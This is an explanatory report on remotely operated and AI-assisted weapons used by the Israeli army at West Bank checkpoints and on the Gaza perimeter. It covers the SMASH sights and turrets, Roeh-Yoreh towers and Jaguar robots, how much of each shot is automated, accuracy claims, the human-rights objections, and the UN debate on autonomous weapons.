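# Robotic and AI-enabled weapons at Israeli checkpoints and borders

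## What are these weapons, and which part of the shot is automated?

The West Bank and the Gaza Strip are Palestinian territories that Israel captured in the 1967 war. Israeli soldiers run checkpoints across the West Bank. Israel has fenced off Gaza, and under the October 2025 ceasefire its forces also hold a zone inside the fence. At several of these places the army uses guns that a soldier aims and fires from a screen, and some have software that follows the target and times the shot.

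Three Israeli companies each make a different kind of weapon equipment used at these sites. Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a family of fire-control systems, which measure a target's position and movement and help a weapon hit it. A soldier can fit a SMASH sight to a rifle, or put both on a motorised mount with cameras, called a remote weapon station. In 2022 the army installed Smart Shooter turrets over a checkpoint in Hebron and over the Al-Aroub refugee camp. Rafael makes Sentry Tech, a line of fixed towers with remotely fired guns on the Gaza perimeter, which the army calls Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-shoots". Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Jaguar, an armed vehicle that can drive a patrol route by itself while a soldier controls the gun. Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries are large arms manufacturers. Smart Shooter was founded in 2011 and employs about 100 people, mostly at Kibbutz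 Yagur in northern Israel, according to All Israel News' *IDF expands deployment of AI-powered SMASH Hopper defense systems*.

Headlines have called the West Bank turrets "AI-powered" (VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*) and "robotic" (the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, 2022). Both words are fair, but neither shows how much the soldier still does. The shot can be divided into six steps, each done by a person or a machine: detecting a possible target, choosing it, tracking it as it moves, aiming the weapon, authorising the shot and releasing the round.

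*Remote control* means only that the operator is away from the weapon. A soldier at a screen may perform all six steps by hand or leave most of them to software. A weapon with a *human in the loop* cannot fire at a target until a person has chosen or approved it, even if software does the tracking and aiming. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a person picks the target and approves the shot, the weapon is not autonomous, even if a computer times the shot.

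The table applies these steps to the three products. Soldiers reportedly choose the target in all of them. The 2022 coverage of the West Bank gives few other details about the Gaza weapons. The Los Angeles Times article mentions a border vehicle with cameras and machine guns, and AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of a report in the newspaper Haaretz, mentions a system in Gaza that fires live ammunition from a distance. "Not stated" means that those two articles do not describe the step, though the makers may have disclosed it elsewhere.

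| Step | SMASH | Roeh-Yoreh | Jaguar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software suggests targets; a person also watches | Not stated | Cameras; any role for software not stated |
| Choose | Person | Person | Person |
| Track | Software | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aim | Software finds the aiming point; the shooter moves the rifle, or motors move the turret | By remote control; any help from software not stated | By remote control; any help from software not stated |
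| Authorise | Person | Person | Person |
| Release | Computer times the shot, unless the user has unlocked the weapon | Remote; any automatic timing not stated | Remote; any automatic timing not stated |

### How SMASH times a shot

A SMASH sight replaces the ordinary optic on a rifle. Its camera feeds a small computer, which searches the image for possible targets. Wasserbly (2023), reporting for the defence publisher Janes, wrote that a box appears around the target and the shooter uses a switch near the front of the rifle to select it and lock on. The computer then tracks the target from one image to the next, even when both target and shooter are moving, and keeps recalculating where the barrel has to point. Smart Shooter's head of product, Shir Ahuvia, gave The Jerusalem Post much the same account, in which the shooter brings the weapon into a "firing window" on the display.

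When the shooter squeezes the trigger, the weapon usually doesn't fire immediately. Instructors at a US military school for shooting down drones explained the delay to Lange (2025) in *Drone busting*. Crosshairs appear in the scope, and the shooter lines them up with the target. Once the computer calculates a good probability of a hit, it sends a signal to the pistol grip that lets the shooter complete the trigger pull. "It calculates, and then it shoots when it's ready to shoot," said Fred Hill, who supervises one of the courses. The wait can last from a few seconds to two minutes. On a hand-held rifle, the soldier aims the barrel, and the computer delays the shot until the barrel is lined up for a likely hit.

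A bullet takes time to arrive, so the computer has to estimate the target's range and speed, aim ahead of it if it is moving, and allow for the bullet's drop. Suppose a drone 100 metres away crosses the line of fire at 10 metres per second, and the bullet averages 800 metres per second. The bullet is in the air for 100 ÷ 800 = 0.125 seconds, during which the drone moves 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 metres. A shooter who aimed straight at the drone would miss by several times the width of a small one. A person running at 3 metres per second would move about 38 centimetres, which is also enough for the shot to miss.

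These calculations assume that the target will keep moving as it has been. At 400 metres, with the same assumed bullet speed, the bullet takes half a second to arrive, and the drone travels 5 metres in that time. A real bullet slows down in flight, so both figures would be higher. If the drone swerves before the bullet arrives, the shot can miss even if the aim was correct when the gun fired.

The hold on the trigger is also a setting that users can turn off. The War Zone's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones* describes it as an option on the British Army's rifles. Scott Thompson, a vice president of Smart Shooter's American subsidiary, said that users can unlock the system and fire at will (Schogol, 2026, *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles*).

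The AI in the current rifle sight detects, locks onto and tracks targets, according to Smart Shooter's 2026 data sheet, *SMASH 3000*, which attributes these abilities to image processing and machine learning. The user can switch between a ground mode and an aerial mode. The recognition is rough. It can find a drone against the sky or a figure in a street, but none of the listed tasks would distinguish a fighter from a bystander, or a man holding a stone from a man holding a telephone. The soldier still decides whether someone is a legitimate target. The software may influence that decision, since a person with a box already drawn around him is easier to lock onto than one the camera has missed.

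Smart Shooter advertises SMASH for hostage scenes, in which the shooter commits by pulling the trigger and the computer then makes "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". The soldier therefore judges the target before the gun fires, when pulling the trigger or earlier. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters, but in ten seconds a man may have dropped his weapon. The computer is checking whether the bullet will hit, so the soldier has to notice the change and call off the shot. Thompson told Schogol (2021), in *Marines are testing a new scope that ‘locks on’ target*, that troops can unlock a target if circumstances require it.

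### How accurate is it?

The claims in the 2026 data sheet are more modest than the company's others. According to the sheet, the sight weighs 740 grams and has a daytime range of up to 300 metres against ground targets and up to 100 metres against small drones.

One reported result for SmartShooter's sight is a hit on a drone at 400 metres. Autonomy Global's *SmartShooter Further Expands AI-Powered Fire-Control Systems for Frontline Counter-Drone Operations* repeats it as a field-trial result without mentioning the weapon. Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025* (2025) traces a 400-metre engagement to joint British and American exercises and adds that the sight was probably on a heavy machine gun. That gun fires a much larger round than a rifle, so the figure doesn't show what a soldier with a rifle can do, and it is even less relevant to a turret firing tear gas.

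The best-known figure, 80%, comes from a chart on the data sheet. It shows both trainees and experienced shooters, standing and without support, hitting a moving target at 100 metres with their first round 80% of the time. With an ordinary red-dot sight, the trainees never did so and the experienced shooters did so 20% of the time. The chart is labelled "Sample test results" and gives neither the number of shots nor the name of the tester. If ten people had fired one shot each, eight hits would make 80%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Thompson told Schogol in 2021 that the round would not release until there was "a 100% solution", but in the company's own chart one first round in five missed.

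The Dutch army tested SMASH over two days in Austria, in harsh weather and at up to 200 metres. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* repeats Smart Shooter's announcement that soldiers hit all 67 drones, using up to three locked shots on each. If each shot had an independent 80% chance of hitting, three shots would bring down a drone 99.2% of the time, and soldiers would hit all 67 in more than half of such trials. Even at 70% a shot, they would do so in about one trial in six. The Dutch result therefore fits the 80% figure well enough, but it doesn't support the company's slogan, "one shot, one hit". The maximum test distance was also double the range that the 2026 sheet gives for drones. An older SMASH 3000 specification, quoted by Task & Purpose, gave 200 metres as the range for locking on, which is easier than hitting.

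US Special Operations Command troops used SMASH in Syria in 2020, but after a combat evaluation the command decided not to adopt it. A spokesman told Schogol that the system offered only "a limited enhanced capability" over the optics that special forces already had. The spokesman also published no hit rates, but the command was a customer and had no reason to exaggerate the system's performance.

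The verdict does not show that SMASH fails, because special forces are already practised shots with good equipment, and on the company's own chart the trainees gained most. British paratroopers noticed the same pattern. The War Zone quotes a post from their brigade saying that medics and signallers, who seldom use their rifles, were shooting more accurately than ever before. The British Army evaluated the sights in 2022 and then bought 225 of them. In its announcement, *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*, the army promises "a high probability of hit" but gives no number. The American army and marines have bought SMASH too. The sight most likely helps an average soldier hit a moving target at short range, but the published figures are not enough to establish by how much.

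Hitting a target is harder in combat than on a firing range. Israeli soldiers have had SMASH sights since 2018, and Ahuvia told The Jerusalem Post that the army bought them for exactly the kind of drone that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, now flies at Israeli troops. But Fabian (2026) reported in *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* that Israeli military officials conceded in the spring of 2026 that they had no effective answer to drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Fabian does not mention SMASH, and perhaps few of the soldiers under attack had it.

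### From the rifle to the turret

Smart Shooter launched its motorised mount, the SMASH Hopper, in July 2020. It holds an ordinary assault rifle with a SMASH sight, and adds a unit that pans and tilts the gun, a device that works the trigger, and a control unit for a remote operator. Ahuvia said the company uses the same core software across its products. A soldier with a hand-held rifle has to swing the barrel onto the aiming point, but on the Hopper motors do this, and the operator only chooses the target and gives the command to fire.

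Smart Shooter advertises longer ranges for the Hopper than for the rifle sight. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* (2024) lists 500 metres by day against ground targets and 300 metres against drones for the standard version. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026) lists 800 and 600 metres. A steady mount and a different camera probably explain much of the difference from the rifle sight, but the figures are again the maker's own.

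The motors limit what the gun can track at close range. The standard motors turn it at up to 20 degrees per second. To follow the drone from the earlier illustration, crossing at 10 metres per second, the gun needs to turn at only about 6 degrees per second when the drone is 100 metres away. Within about 29 metres, the gun could not turn fast enough. It could almost always turn fast enough to follow a person on foot.

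Company sources told Lappin that safety features in the software and hardware ensure that only the operator can fire a Hopper (*Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*). According to the Los Angeles Times, the chief executive, Michal Mor, said of the West Bank turrets that a person must select both the target and the munition, and that there is always "a man in the loop". The turret fires only after the software has assessed wind, distance and speed.

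The brochures list "automatic scanning and target detection" and an engagement cycle with two modes, "Automatic & Manual", but define neither mode. "Automatic" probably means, as it does on the rifle, that the operator approves the shot and the computer times it. "Manual" would then mean that the operator fires at will. This reading fits what Mor and Lappin's sources said, but those assurances also come from the company. The uncertainty matters more on a turret than on a rifle because the Hopper can already detect, track, aim and time a shot. Only the requirement that a person choose and approve the target separates it from an autonomous weapon, and an outsider cannot verify from a brochure how firmly the design enforces that requirement.

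Smart Shooter confirmed to the technology news site The Register that the West Bank turrets are its Hopper model. The Register's report survives in Vumetric's *Israel sets robotic target-tracking turrets in the West Bank* (2022). The company's brochures, including *SMASH HOPPER* (March 2024), list only rifles in the two standard NATO calibres, but the turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Armies call these crowd-control munitions non-lethal, though they can injure severely or kill. Either the army is using a variant that the brochures leave out or someone has adapted the mount.

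The published accuracy figures therefore do not apply to those two sites. A sponge-tipped bullet flies far more slowly than a rifle bullet. At an assumed average speed of 80 metres per second, it would take almost 0.4 seconds to cover 30 metres. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second would move more than half a metre in that time, roughly the distance from the middle of the chest to the thigh or the head.

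## What was installed in Hebron and Al-Aroub, and are the objections sound?

Hebron is the largest city in the West Bank. Israeli settlers live in its centre, where the army guards them and controls Palestinians' movement. The army's Checkpoint 56 stands on Shuhada Street, once a busy shopping street, near the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood. A resident named Eyad told Amnesty International that the checkpoint, the heavy military presence and nearly 30 years of movement restrictions and shop closures had "killed all forms of social life". Demonstrators and soldiers have often clashed there.

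In September 2022 a remotely operated gun appeared above the Shuhada Street checkpoint. Issa Amro, founder of the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements, helped publicize it. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) credits its photograph to him and his group. He told Haaretz that hundreds of people pass the spot. A video of the gun was on social media by 24 September, in a post that The EurAsian Times reproduced. Haaretz reported the installation at about the same time, and Israel National News, citing Haaretz, wrote that it had happened the week before.

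The Associated Press (AP) reported on 16 November that the army had put two more guns on a guard tower above Al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp in the southern West Bank. Its photograph of the guns, printed in the Los Angeles Times, was taken on 6 October. Haaretz had written in September that Hebron was the only site in the West Bank, so either the army added Al-Aroub within about two weeks or Haaretz had missed it. The AP also wrote that the Hebron gun was installed "about a month ago", which is several weeks too late.

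The post that The EurAsian Times reproduced called the gun an "AI-powered automatic weapon", and ZNetwork also called it automatic. "Automatic" normally means that a weapon keeps firing while the trigger is held down, like a machine gun. Neither the army nor Smart Shooter has described the turrets that way, and a machine gun does not fire tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets. The turrets do use AI to find possible targets, follow the chosen one and time the shot. But a soldier chooses the target, from inside a guard tower according to the Associated Press.

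The army's account of the ammunition changed twice in two months. It first told Haaretz that it was considering remote control for "approved" crowd-dispersal methods, excluding live fire. After Haaretz published, the army added that the pilot would use only sponge-tipped bullets, according to the copy of the report at AURDIP. By November, the Associated Press was citing the army as saying that the system also fired tear gas. The army may have meant the sponge-tipped limit to apply only to Hebron. ZNetwork reported that the gun was incapable of firing anything but sponge-tipped bullets, which goes further than the army's statement about how it intended to use the gun.

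The army had earlier installed another remote-controlled crowd-control weapon in the West Bank, a cannon on the separation wall in Bethlehem that fires "skunk", a foul-smelling liquid. Its statements about that weapon also conflicted. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall* first reported, citing the army, that the cannon could fire tear gas too, but was corrected after the army told the Israeli rights group B'Tselem that it could not.

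### What the guns have done

Almost all the evidence that the turrets have been used comes from a few witnesses in Al-Aroub. They told the Associated Press that the turrets fire tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets when young Palestinians come into the streets and throw stones and firebombs at soldiers. Residents said the guns fire without warning and have repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, said the gun was faster than the soldiers and described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill.

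These accounts of the gas are credible, but they cannot show how much of it came from the turrets, since soldiers on foot were in the camp at the same time. They also don't show whether the army used more gas than before. The Hebron coverage describes the gun and people's fears about it, but does not report it firing.

Haaretz noted several incidents in the West Bank and Israel in which sponge-tipped bullets caused serious injuries, and Dror Sadot of B'Tselem said they can kill. Neither Haaretz nor the Associated Press links an injury to one of these turrets, but that is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, because a doctor cannot tell from a wound whether a soldier or a turret fired the round. Unless a witness saw the shot, only the army's records would show which it was.

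It is unclear whether the guns are still in use. In May 2024 Mnar Adley, the founder of the campaigning site MintPress News, wrote that the Hebron gun sat on top of the checkpoint, pointing at the market. She did not say when anyone last saw it there, and she repeated the army's 2022 statement as if it were current. Her article appears to contain the latest published sighting of the Hebron gun. There seems to be no published sighting at Al-Aroub after November 2022, and the army has not announced whether or how the pilot ended.

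### Accuracy, distance and the number of shots

Amro's main safety objection was that the army had put the gun in a crowded place, where any failure could affect many people. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, answered safety concerns by saying that a person chooses the target. She also said soldiers can watch particular people in a crowd and lock the turret onto particular parts of the body. The army said its soldiers can aim at "less sensitive" areas and avoid bystanders, and that the system makes inaccurate fire less likely.

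These answers address the risk that the gun misses, but Amro was worried that it would malfunction. If two people cross in front of the camera and the tracker jumps from one to the other, the gun may hit someone the soldier did not choose, unless the soldier notices in time. Nobody has reported such a failure at either site, and a single stray sponge-tipped bullet would not hurt hundreds of people. But neither the company nor the army has said how often the tracker loses its target in a crowd, which is the figure needed to assess his concern.

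The accuracy argument has a bigger gap: it doesn't apply to tear gas. Even when a computer puts the canister exactly where the soldier wanted it, the gas drifts into the houses of people who have thrown nothing. The residents of Al-Aroub complained mostly about gas, so the army's best argument doesn't address most of their complaint.

The argument for a mounted launcher is stronger with sponge-tipped bullets, though unproven, because a steady mount should aim more accurately than a frightened soldier with a hand-held launcher. But the bullet is slow, and a shot aimed at someone's thigh can hit their face if they bend down.

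Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who is now a vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they feel no emotion and aim better. Only the better aim carries over fully to these turrets, since a soldier still decides whether to shoot, though he may well be calmer in a tower than in an alley with stones landing around him. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that a machine without fear or anger also lacks the ordinary human reluctance to hurt people. It is unclear how much of that reluctance a remote operator keeps when he sees the target only on a screen.

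Even if each shot is better, the total harm depends on how many shots soldiers fire. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers with hand-held launchers fire 100 sponge-tipped bullets in a month and 10% hit someone in the head, causing 10 head injuries. Suppose a turret then halves that share to 5%. If soldiers still fire 100 rounds, there will be 5 head injuries, but if firing has become so easy and safe that they fire 300, there will be 15. So the critics could be right about the total harm even if Scharre and the army are right about each shot.

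The army could settle much of this by publishing how many rounds of each kind the turrets fired, where they struck people, and the same figures for soldiers on foot nearby. It told the Associated Press that it was testing the system, so it presumably collected such data. Neither the army nor Smart Shooter appears to have published any.

Distance does protect soldiers, and they face real danger. In October 2026 attackers near Hebron killed two soldiers and wounded three in a gun battle of about 20 minutes, according to Bloemhof (2026), in *Helmet camera footage shows Israeli forces battling terrorists near Hebron*. A turret firing sponge-tipped bullets would be little use against gunmen, but it could spare soldiers from stones and firebombs. Mor went further and said that keeping soldiers away from the violence reduces casualties in general. The student's account from Al-Aroub doesn't fit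 that claim well, because soldiers came into the camp anyway and the gun fired over the clash, so the army had added a weapon to the raid without taking any soldiers out of it.

Distance also makes it harder for the operator to talk to people. Human Rights Watch notes that police can calm a crowd by speaking to it, and that a person facing a machine may not know how to behave. Its report is about autonomous weapons, but both points hold for a gun on a tower with nobody beside it, especially if it fires without warning. A loudspeaker would help a good deal if operators were required to use it. Human Rights Watch is also concerned that the mere presence of such weapons can deter people from protesting, which could be happening in Hebron even if the gun there has never fired.

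### Hacking, accountability and live ammunition

Amro told the Associated Press that Hebron residents feared someone might hack the gun. Neither Mor nor the army has addressed this in their published answers. Lappin reported that the standard Hopper can connect to a command-and-control system by cable or wirelessly. A cable running down to a soldier in the same tower would be hard for an outsider to reach, though a wireless link would be easier. Nobody has said which the army uses, and there is no report of a hack. The residents also feared that a soldier authorized to operate the gun would misuse it, which is more likely than a hack because it requires no technical skill.

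On misuse, the army said that the technology improves supervision of its soldiers. That could be true, because the weapon has cameras and a computer and could record who fired, at whom, and what the target was doing. This is far more than is usually known about a shot from a hand-held launcher. But supervisors inside the army would hold that record. The army hasn't said that it keeps the footage or that an injured person could obtain it, and a Palestinian hit by a round from the tower can't see from the street which soldier fired.

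Amro complained that Palestinians were being experimented on and that the companies behind such technology answer to nobody. Human Rights Watch warns of an "accountability gap" with autonomous weapons, because it is hard to convict an operator for something a machine did unpredictably. In Hebron that gap is small as long as a soldier chooses each target, because the soldier is responsible for the choice. The practical difficulty is getting anyone to investigate. Independent monitoring became harder on 31 October 2022, a few weeks after the gun appeared. Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism* reports that soldiers raided the office of Amro's group that day, also on Shuhada Street, and declared it a closed military zone.

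Scharre also warned that without international norms, it is only a matter of time before such systems use deadly force. The army said it did not plan to fire live ammunition remotely from the West Bank turrets, but that is a policy, which it could change. The Hopper normally carries an assault rifle, so switching to bullets would probably take a different gun on the mount, some adjustment and an order. The army had already fired live ammunition remotely in Gaza, and a plan for live-fire towers in the West Bank followed in 2024. Scharre's warning is the best-supported objection, although nobody has reported live fire from the turrets in Hebron or Al-Aroub.

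Omar Shakir, then Human Rights Watch's director for Israel and Palestine, made the broadest criticism. He told the Associated Press that Israel was on a "slide toward the digital dehumanization of weapons systems" and was creating "a powder keg for human rights abuse". Human Rights Watch uses "digital dehumanisation" to mean letting a machine find and attack people by measurable traits such as heat or weight, reducing them to data points. The turret finds people but leaves the decision to attack to a soldier, so the term goes too far as a description of the 2022 guns. Shakir was describing a direction, though, and the design supports his concern because the soldier's decision is the main step left to automate.

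### Does the gun use face recognition?

The same checkpoint also has a system that identifies people. Amnesty International's *Israeli authorities are using facial recognition technology to entrench apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, an experimental system that scans Palestinians' faces at military checkpoints in Hebron. Amnesty counted at least 24 cameras, microphones and other sensors at Checkpoint 56. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* says that the army has used Red Wolf since 2022 and that, according to Amnesty, the databases behind it hold only Palestinians' data. The army replied that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations".

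Adley's article describes Red Wolf and the gun as parts of one surveillance network in Hebron, but does not report that either sends anything to the other. Smart Shooter's published material lists detecting and tracking people, neither of which requires identifying them. On this evidence, the two systems are at the same checkpoint but may not be connected.

The Hopper can link to other military systems, so it could technically be connected to a face-recognition database. The army's older one, Blue Wolf, includes soldiers' negative impressions of how a Palestinian behaved towards them, according to the Haaretz report. An operator who saw such a note beside a face might pick that person out of a crowd because of something a soldier wrote months earlier. The army should therefore say whether the gun receives such data. Amro's complaint about the cameras shows why residents would not assume that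 it doesn't. He told Amnesty that they don't know how soldiers use the information and have no influence over the system.

### Would rules on autonomous weapons cover it?

The turret is probably not an autonomous weapon, if it works as Mor says. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as autonomous only if no person approves the shot, and it excludes software that only helps soldiers choose targets. The American definition, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), would make the turret "semi-autonomous", because it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

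The United Nations talks in Geneva have used a similar test. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can qualify even when its user means only to injure. The army would therefore have to argue that the turret falls outside the definition because a soldier intervenes in those tasks, not because it fires sponge-tipped bullets.

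How much the soldier must do is still disputed. Sari, a law professor at Exeter, argues that selecting a target means gradually narrowing down candidates, that people and machines usually share this work, and that definitions should look at how they divide it. On a Hopper, the software may propose several figures and the soldier picks one. He has much less of a real choice if he approves whichever figure the software proposes first than if he has time to look at the street.

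The experts' chair gave a stricter reading in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. If the Hopper's undefined "Automatic" mode allows firing without a person's approval, the weapon might qualify even though the army always has a soldier choose the targets. He also distinguished between a group of targets picked by personnel and a category within which the system picks them. By that test, a soldier who marks three stone-throwers has chosen the targets, but if he told the gun to fire at anyone who crossed a line, the gun would be choosing them. All 128 states in the talks then agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

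Another difficulty is that the draft relies on international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, whereas dispersing a demonstration is policing, even when soldiers do it. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the text had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It warned that such weapons could spread to law enforcement, where force must be a last resort. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing, with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force. This could apply to the turrets, although an attentive operator who understood the system and could stop it might well satisfy that duty.

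Existing policing standards are stricter on one point. Two United Nations special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, wrote in 2016 that officials at a demonstration must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", a line Human Rights Watch cites. On the turret, a soldier gives the command and a computer times the shot. If the delay is a fraction of a second, the soldier is in control by any sensible reading. If the gun can wait much longer for a good shot, as the rifle version can, it is harder to say that he is. The older requirements of necessity and proportionality apply with or without a computer, and firing gas up and down a hillside of homes could breach them either way.

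New rules are some way off in any case. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the Geneva conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty, but it appeared on a minor news site and doesn't quote an Israeli statement.

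## How do the remote guns and robotic vehicles on the Gaza perimeter work, and how have they performed?

The guns on the Gaza perimeter are older than the West Bank turrets, and they fire live ammunition. Each Roeh-Yoreh tower has cameras and a machine gun at the top. *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (Shachtman, 2009) described a plan to network the guns with ground sensors and drones along the 60-kilometre border. Fibre-optic cable would connect each gun to a remote operator.

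First, a sensor or a soldier watching the cameras detects someone near the fence. An operator in a control room then opens the top of the tower and brings out the gun, according to StrategyPage (2010), a military news site. The gun has its own camera, which works at night and can zoom in, and soldiers switch to radar in fog. The operator examines the person on her screen, aims with a joystick and, once she has authority to fire, presses a button.

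Many of the operators are young women doing their military service. Ha'aretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes a control room at Kissufim, beside the border, where six soldiers aged 18 and 19 watched black-and-white screens. The gun operator sat on a raised podium in the middle of the room. The article describes the system as identifying "a band of militants or a lone individual", which may mean only that the camera is sharp enough for a soldier to make them out.

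The soldiers operating Roeh-Yoreh are responsible for both aiming and firing, according to *Remote-controlled killing* (Cook, 2010). By that description, the system is less automated than a SMASH turret. Shachtman called the planned network a set of "automated kill zones", but accounts of the working system don't support that phrase.

Sources differ on the gun's calibre. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives 7.62 mm, an ordinary machine-gun calibre, while Shachtman cites plans for a half-inch (12.7 mm) gun. StrategyPage reports that some towers have one and some the other, which probably explains the difference. It gives a range of 800 metres for the smaller gun and 2,000 metres for the larger.

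The gun's range determines how many towers the army needs. A gun that reaches 2 kilometres in each direction covers 4 kilometres of fence, so 15 could just cover 60 kilometres. StrategyPage estimates 16 or 17, allowing for some overlap. With the smaller gun, the army would need at least 38. But Cook wrote that there was an armed tower every few hundred metres, which would mean well over a hundred. If there are only 16 or 17, losing one gun would leave a gap of more than 3 kilometres.

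The start date is also slightly uncertain. Ynet's *'See-Shoot' firing system on the way to Israel Police* says the army has used the system since 2008, but Shachtman was still describing "initial deployment plans" in June 2009. Greenberg's early report, *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*, may explain the difference. It describes a single gun north of the Strip that was not yet officially operational, with more to follow along the fence.

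### Whom have the guns killed?

One of the few shootings that reports tie to the system took place in December 2009. According to a Jerusalem Post report summarised by JMCC, a Palestinian media centre, an operator fired on four people heading for the northern part of the border, killing two and wounding a third. Soldiers then directed an attack helicopter to finish the attack. The Post described the four as terrorists on their way to infiltrate Israel.

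StrategyPage wrote three months later that the towers had killed "dozens" of Palestinian terrorists, but it gave no source. The United Nations humanitarian office (OCHA) has better figures for deaths near the fence, though they cover every kind of Israeli fire. Its report *The humanitarian impact of restrictions on access to land* says that Israeli forces killed 164 Palestinians and injured more than 17,000 there between 30 March and 31 July 2018, a period of mass demonstrations. It also counts two farmers killed and at least 26 injured near the fence since the 2014 war, apart from demonstrations and clashes. Some of these people may have been hit from a tower, but the totals don't show how many.

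A military official told Greenberg that soldiers using the gun would be able to distinguish "between terrorists and innocent civilians". To check that claim, an outsider would need a list of the people the operators shot and what each was doing, which the army could use its cameras to compile.

### From the Guardium to the Jaguar

Because the towers are fixed in place, the army has also sent robotic vehicles along the fence. The first was the Guardium, a small unmanned patrol car that entered service in the late 2000s and mainly carried cameras. The Jaguar, which the army announced in April 2021, carries a 7.62 mm machine gun that can fire while the vehicle is parked or moving.

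The Jaguar is a semi-autonomous vehicle. An operator gives it a destination, and it plans a route, drives there and steers around obstacles using cameras and dozens of other sensors. It can also recharge itself. The army describes automation in the driving but not in the gun, which soldiers control remotely. IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021) says that observers and commanders keep "full operational control".

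The Jaguar has six wheels and an electric motor, which gives off little heat and so makes the vehicle harder to spot with a thermal camera. It also has headlights and a loudspeaker, so an operator can warn someone before firing. The army says the Jaguar can destroy itself if captured. The Jerusalem Post instead reports that the vehicle sends its exact position to a drone so that the army can destroy it from the air, though it may have both safeguards.

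The army said the robot was meant to replace soldiers on patrols where Palestinian armed groups could attack them. Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Kuperstein, who headed the army's robotics work, said it reduced soldiers' "friction with the enemy". Accounts differ on when the robot began patrolling. The army wrote in April 2021 that it was already watching the border around the clock, but The Jerusalem Post reported about two months later that the Gaza division would "soon deploy" it.

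### What happened on 7 October 2023?

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. The attackers first tried to disable the border defences. They flew drones over the fence and dropped explosives on some of the remote guns and on the generators of communications towers, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Snipers shot at the cameras. Ynet reported that the drones blew up the machine guns on the roofs of Roeh-Yoreh posts, making it easier for thousands of attackers to cross.

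The army knew that Hamas had such weapons. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that air force intelligence had tracked the group's drones for years, and that Hamas owned several dozen small unmanned aircraft as well as attack drones. The air force detected unusual drone activity before the attack and passed the information on, but nobody recognised what it meant.

At least two operators kept firing after the drones and snipers attacked, so the Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF* overstates the damage when it says the attack left the border "instantly" defenceless. There appears to be no published count of the towers that failed along the whole border. The army investigated the battles place by place, and its findings on the village of Netiv HaAsara show most clearly what the guns could do.

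The Roeh-Yoreh operator at Netiv HaAsara, a village a few hundred metres from Gaza's northern edge, killed a "double-digit number" of attackers trying to storm the village, according to Ynet's *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*. That is far more than in the 2009 shooting. But the sector had only one working control station for its four remotely controlled heavy machine guns, so the operator had to choose which gun to use, and the other three were idle even though nobody had destroyed them.

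The attackers on foot also failed to breach the village wall because of their own technical error, so the gun was not the only thing that kept them out. Three others, who had already flown over the wall on motorised paragliders, murdered 17 civilians.

A surviving observer said that at the Nahal Oz base, Shir Eilat, the officer in charge of the observers, shot several attackers dead with Roeh-Yoreh before it stopped working altogether. Eilat was killed that day. The account appears in *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), an oral history based on dozens of interviews. Observers in all the control rooms the researchers studied kept reporting what they saw, though in some rooms only until their equipment failed.

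Attackers also reached the control rooms. WJCT's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) had shown a gun near Nahal Oz whose operators sat only a couple of miles away, on a small base next to the border. Rotlevy and colleagues write that Hamas understood how important these rooms were and concentrated its attack on them and their cameras. The Nahal Oz control room burned down, and attackers killed or abducted most of the women in it. The guns had moved soldiers back from the fence, but not far enough to protect them once attackers got through.

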